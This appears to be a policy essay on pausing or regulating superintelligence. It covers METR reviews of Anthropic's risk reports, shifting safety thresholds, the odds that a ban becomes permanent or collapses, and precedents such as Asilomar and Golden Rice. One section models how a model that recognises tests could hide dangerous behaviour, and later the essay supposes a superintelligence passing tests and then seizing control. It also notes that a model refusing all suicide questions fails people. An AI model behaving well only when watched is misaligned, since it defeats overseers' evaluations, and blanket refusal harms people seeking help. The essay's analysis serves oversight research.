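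They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They got the impression, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but removed nothing.

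The review supports approving the July models but does little to support approving their successors. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, each improvement in its capabilities makes the argument for its safety less convincing. A company that wanted to build a much stronger model would need good evidence about alignment and safeguards, and the reviewers found the report inadequate on both.

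In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, but agreed with the claim because of evidence that had appeared since the report. A regulator who has to approve a model in advance cannot use evidence from the following months.

#### Secrets and thresholds

METR published two more assessments in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read Anthropic's policy and concluded that its "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". Experts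 can evidently disagree about whether a company has reached a threshold, even one the company set itself.

For the other assessment, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. But outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

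Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His worry is reasonable, because the evidence that would justify letting development proceed can also help a rival. Carlsmith expects the same problem between states.

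A national regulator with a legal right to see everything could solve most of the problem within one country. Evaluators now see only what companies choose to show them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this with bank examiners, who are much more independent. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which should make later reviews better informed, but Anthropic still sets the terms.

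A lenient assessor could approve the models of July 2026 on today's evidence, but one who required broad scientific agreement could not. The same evidence would be a poor basis for approving superintelligence under any serious test.

### When a model recognises the test

GPT-6 Astra can tell about half the time that researchers are testing it, and this could undermine any test that depends on watching how a model behaves. Suppose a dangerous model would do something revealing in 1% of the situations where it thinks nobody is testing it. If it never recognises a test, 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it recognises half of them and behaves perfectly in those, the chance falls to 78%. If it recognises 90%, the chance is 26%. Researchers could run more tests to compensate, but that wouldn't help against a model that recognises every test.

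In its review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's ability to detect tests might weaken the results. In a later version of the review, METR (2026) judged the risk "very low but not negligible" and noted that similar behaviour might have gone undetected. Anthropic's August report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

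Safety tests can mislead even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's advice that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Scores can change when researchers switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A model may handle the first message of a conversation well but give a harmful answer by the fifth. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who need help.

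A legal pass mark would make this harder, because companies would have a strong reason to train models to pass. Regulators could keep some tests secret, watch how models behave in real use, and look inside them for signs of deception. These methods would help, but none is yet reliable enough to use alone.

### Too strict or too loose

Requiring a test that nobody can pass amounts to a halt. For example, if regulators demanded a mathematical proof that a superintelligence would never harm anyone, they would have to define harm mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that.

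A test can also be so easy that everybody passes. Companies would fill in forms, wait a few weeks and build what they had already planned. This may be worse than no test, because the public would think that somebody had checked.

| Test | How it becomes a halt | How it restricts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement and public support | A few dissenting experts can block approval forever | The government picks experts who already agree |
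| Monthly risk ceiling | Assessors assume the worst about whatever they cannot measure | Assessors accept the company's optimistic estimates |
| Checkpoints | The thresholds require proof | The company can change the thresholds |
| Waiting period | An agency keeps extending it | It runs out whatever the evaluators find |

Anthropic's safety policy shows how voluntary thresholds can loosen. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of the policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. The policy does give Anthropic's leaders and board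 chances to veto big advances.

Anthropic does sometimes hold models back. Amodei says it had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He says the delay probably lost it a good part of its lead. A company that stops alone also can't make its rivals stop. That is a decent reason for flexibility in a voluntary policy, but a better reason to put the test into law, which would also bind its rivals.

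#### A threshold that moves

Carlsmith would avoid both failures by adjusting the standard to circumstances. For example, he would let it change if unapproved projects were catching up, since holding back the most careful developer might then make things worse.

By his reasoning, people should keep waiting as long as another year lowers the risk from AI by more than it adds in other ways. In the example from Binder's model, where safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they would go ahead once the risk had fallen to about 1%.

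However, this rule becomes more permissive when research stalls. If safety work removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, people would launch at a risk of about 10%, because waiting would reduce it so little. A strict survival condition would forbid that launch. The two approaches agree only while research is progressing well. Legislators should decide in advance which to follow, because the pressure to relax the standard will be greatest when the remaining problems are hardest to solve.

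### Might it never end?

Bostrom worries that a worldwide ban on superintelligence could become permanent even if the governments that signed it meant it to be temporary. This could happen in several ways without anyone choosing it.

Officials who approve a system that causes a disaster will get the blame, but few people will blame them if their refusal to approve one means a cure is never discovered. This gives them a reason to keep asking for more studies. An agency with thousands of inspectors would lose much of its purpose if it declared the problem solved. People who grow up under a ban may come to see the technology as wrong in itself. An authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might also be able to resist people who later want to restart it.

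A ban on superintelligence lasts only as long as officials keep declining to approve it. If they have a 5% chance of approving it in any given year, the ban has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years.

A contributor to the forum LessWrong argued in November 2026 that AI development may not regain its momentum once it is lost. This is plausible for an industry that depends on constant investment. Investors pay for huge data centres because they expect the next model to earn the money back. Chip factories need a steady flow of orders, and researchers learn how to run very large training projects by running them. After 20 years of prohibition, the money would have gone elsewhere and many of those researchers would have retired.

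Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, replies that people will not forget a technology this valuable. She is probably right that the knowledge would last. The published research and existing models would survive, and anyone who restarted the work could expect enormous rewards. But her reply addresses the worry about lost momentum better than the worry that officials would never give approval, because the law can still forbid work that people remember how to do.

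*Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, argues that people too often dismiss the idea of slowing some AI research before examining the options. People also too often judge whether a restriction would be permanent before examining how it could end. A treaty could require governments to decide, on fixed dates, whether to keep the restriction, publish their reasons, and describe the evidence that would change their decision. It could also lapse unless governments renewed it, but it might then lapse while the danger was still high.

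#### Collapse

A ban may be more likely to collapse than to last forever. Carlsmith doubts that a stop could hold for decades among countries that don't trust one another. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a ban, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but automated research could speed it up.

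Reducing one of these dangers tends to increase the other. A weak ban probably won't last long enough to become permanent, but it may end with the least careful developer in the lead. A ban with enough surveillance to catch every secret project would be much less likely to collapse, but also much harder to lift.

#### How much the chance of permanence matters

Someone who cares about humanity's whole future might have to choose between launching superintelligence now, with a 10% risk of extinction, and a ten-year pause that lowers the risk to 5%. If a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 5%. If a future without superintelligence would be half as good as one with it, the limit rises to 11%. If it would be at least 90% as good, the pause is worthwhile even if it is certain to become permanent.

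The dispute over a permanent ban is partly about how good human life could be without superintelligence. Someone who hopes for trillions of future people in other star systems will fear such a ban almost as much as extinction, while someone who thinks people could flourish for thousands of years with ordinary science will fear it much less. Dying patients have more reason than either to worry, because they would not live to see the end of even a 30-year ban.

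### What happened to earlier restrictions

#### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes from animal tumour viruses to bacteria, until researchers had evaluated the dangers or found ways to keep the organisms from spreading.

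About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, and recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. Scientists could do the safest experiments in ordinary laboratories and the riskiest ones only in sealed facilities. They would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into formal guidelines in June 1976, and relaxed them from 1979 as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

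The seven-month pause did not destroy the field, and the medicines arrived soon afterwards. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. A hepatitis B vaccine made with the same methods followed in 1986. The rules did cause some inconvenience. In 1978, a Harvard team had to fly to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England to attempt its insulin experiments.

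This is the best precedent for a conditional restriction. The scientists said at the start what they were waiting for, then replaced a general stop with graded rules that they could loosen as they learned more.

#### Golden Rice and Italian reactors

Golden Rice fared much worse. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues reported that they had engineered rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

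In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially, but a Philippine court revoked that permission in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life to a decade of delay. Their assumption that farmers could have started growing the rice in the early 2000s is optimistic, because the first version contained too little beta-carotene and a later one had disappointing yields. Regulation and opposition account for only part of the delay, but even a fraction of that loss would be terrible.

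Golden Rice's developers had to satisfy one authority after another, and opponents could challenge each approval, even though no law banned the crop permanently. Supporters of a conditional ban on AI should take this seriously, because their ban could turn into an indefinite halt in the same way.

Italy shows how long a decision by voters can last. After the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country had shut its last reactors by 1990. A government that wanted to build new ones lost another referendum in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident. In 2025, ministers were again drafting laws to bring nuclear power back. Italians had gone without the technology for 35 years, though they had not forgotten it, as Grace would predict.

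#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Golden Rice and Italy's reactors suggest a real danger that a restriction will become permanent, and Asilomar suggests that good design can prevent this. But these cases are weak evidence about how likely a ban on superintelligence is to end well.

The 1974 pause involved a small group of scientists, most of whom worked in universities and had little money at stake. AI companies have investors to repay and rivals who may overtake them within months. Even in the 1970s, the pause did not cover everyone. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972, then ran a huge secret programme that used genetic engineering to make them.

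Biologists could also learn from small mistakes. They tested weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, and the bacteria could not recognise a test or try to pass it. Any that escaped would probably have died, and if they had survived, doctors might have contained an outbreak. A superintelligence, by contrast, might behave well in every test and seize control afterwards, when nobody could correct the error.

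The precedents in which a restriction did harm are imperfect for the opposite reason. Farmers could have stopped planting Golden Rice if its critics had turned out to be right, and if the critics were wrong, children went blind for nothing. The long delay is therefore much harder to defend than a similar delay for a system that might kill everyone. Italy could buy electricity from French reactors while it had none of its own, and it can now hire foreign engineers to build some. Under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, no other country would have an active industry to draw on.
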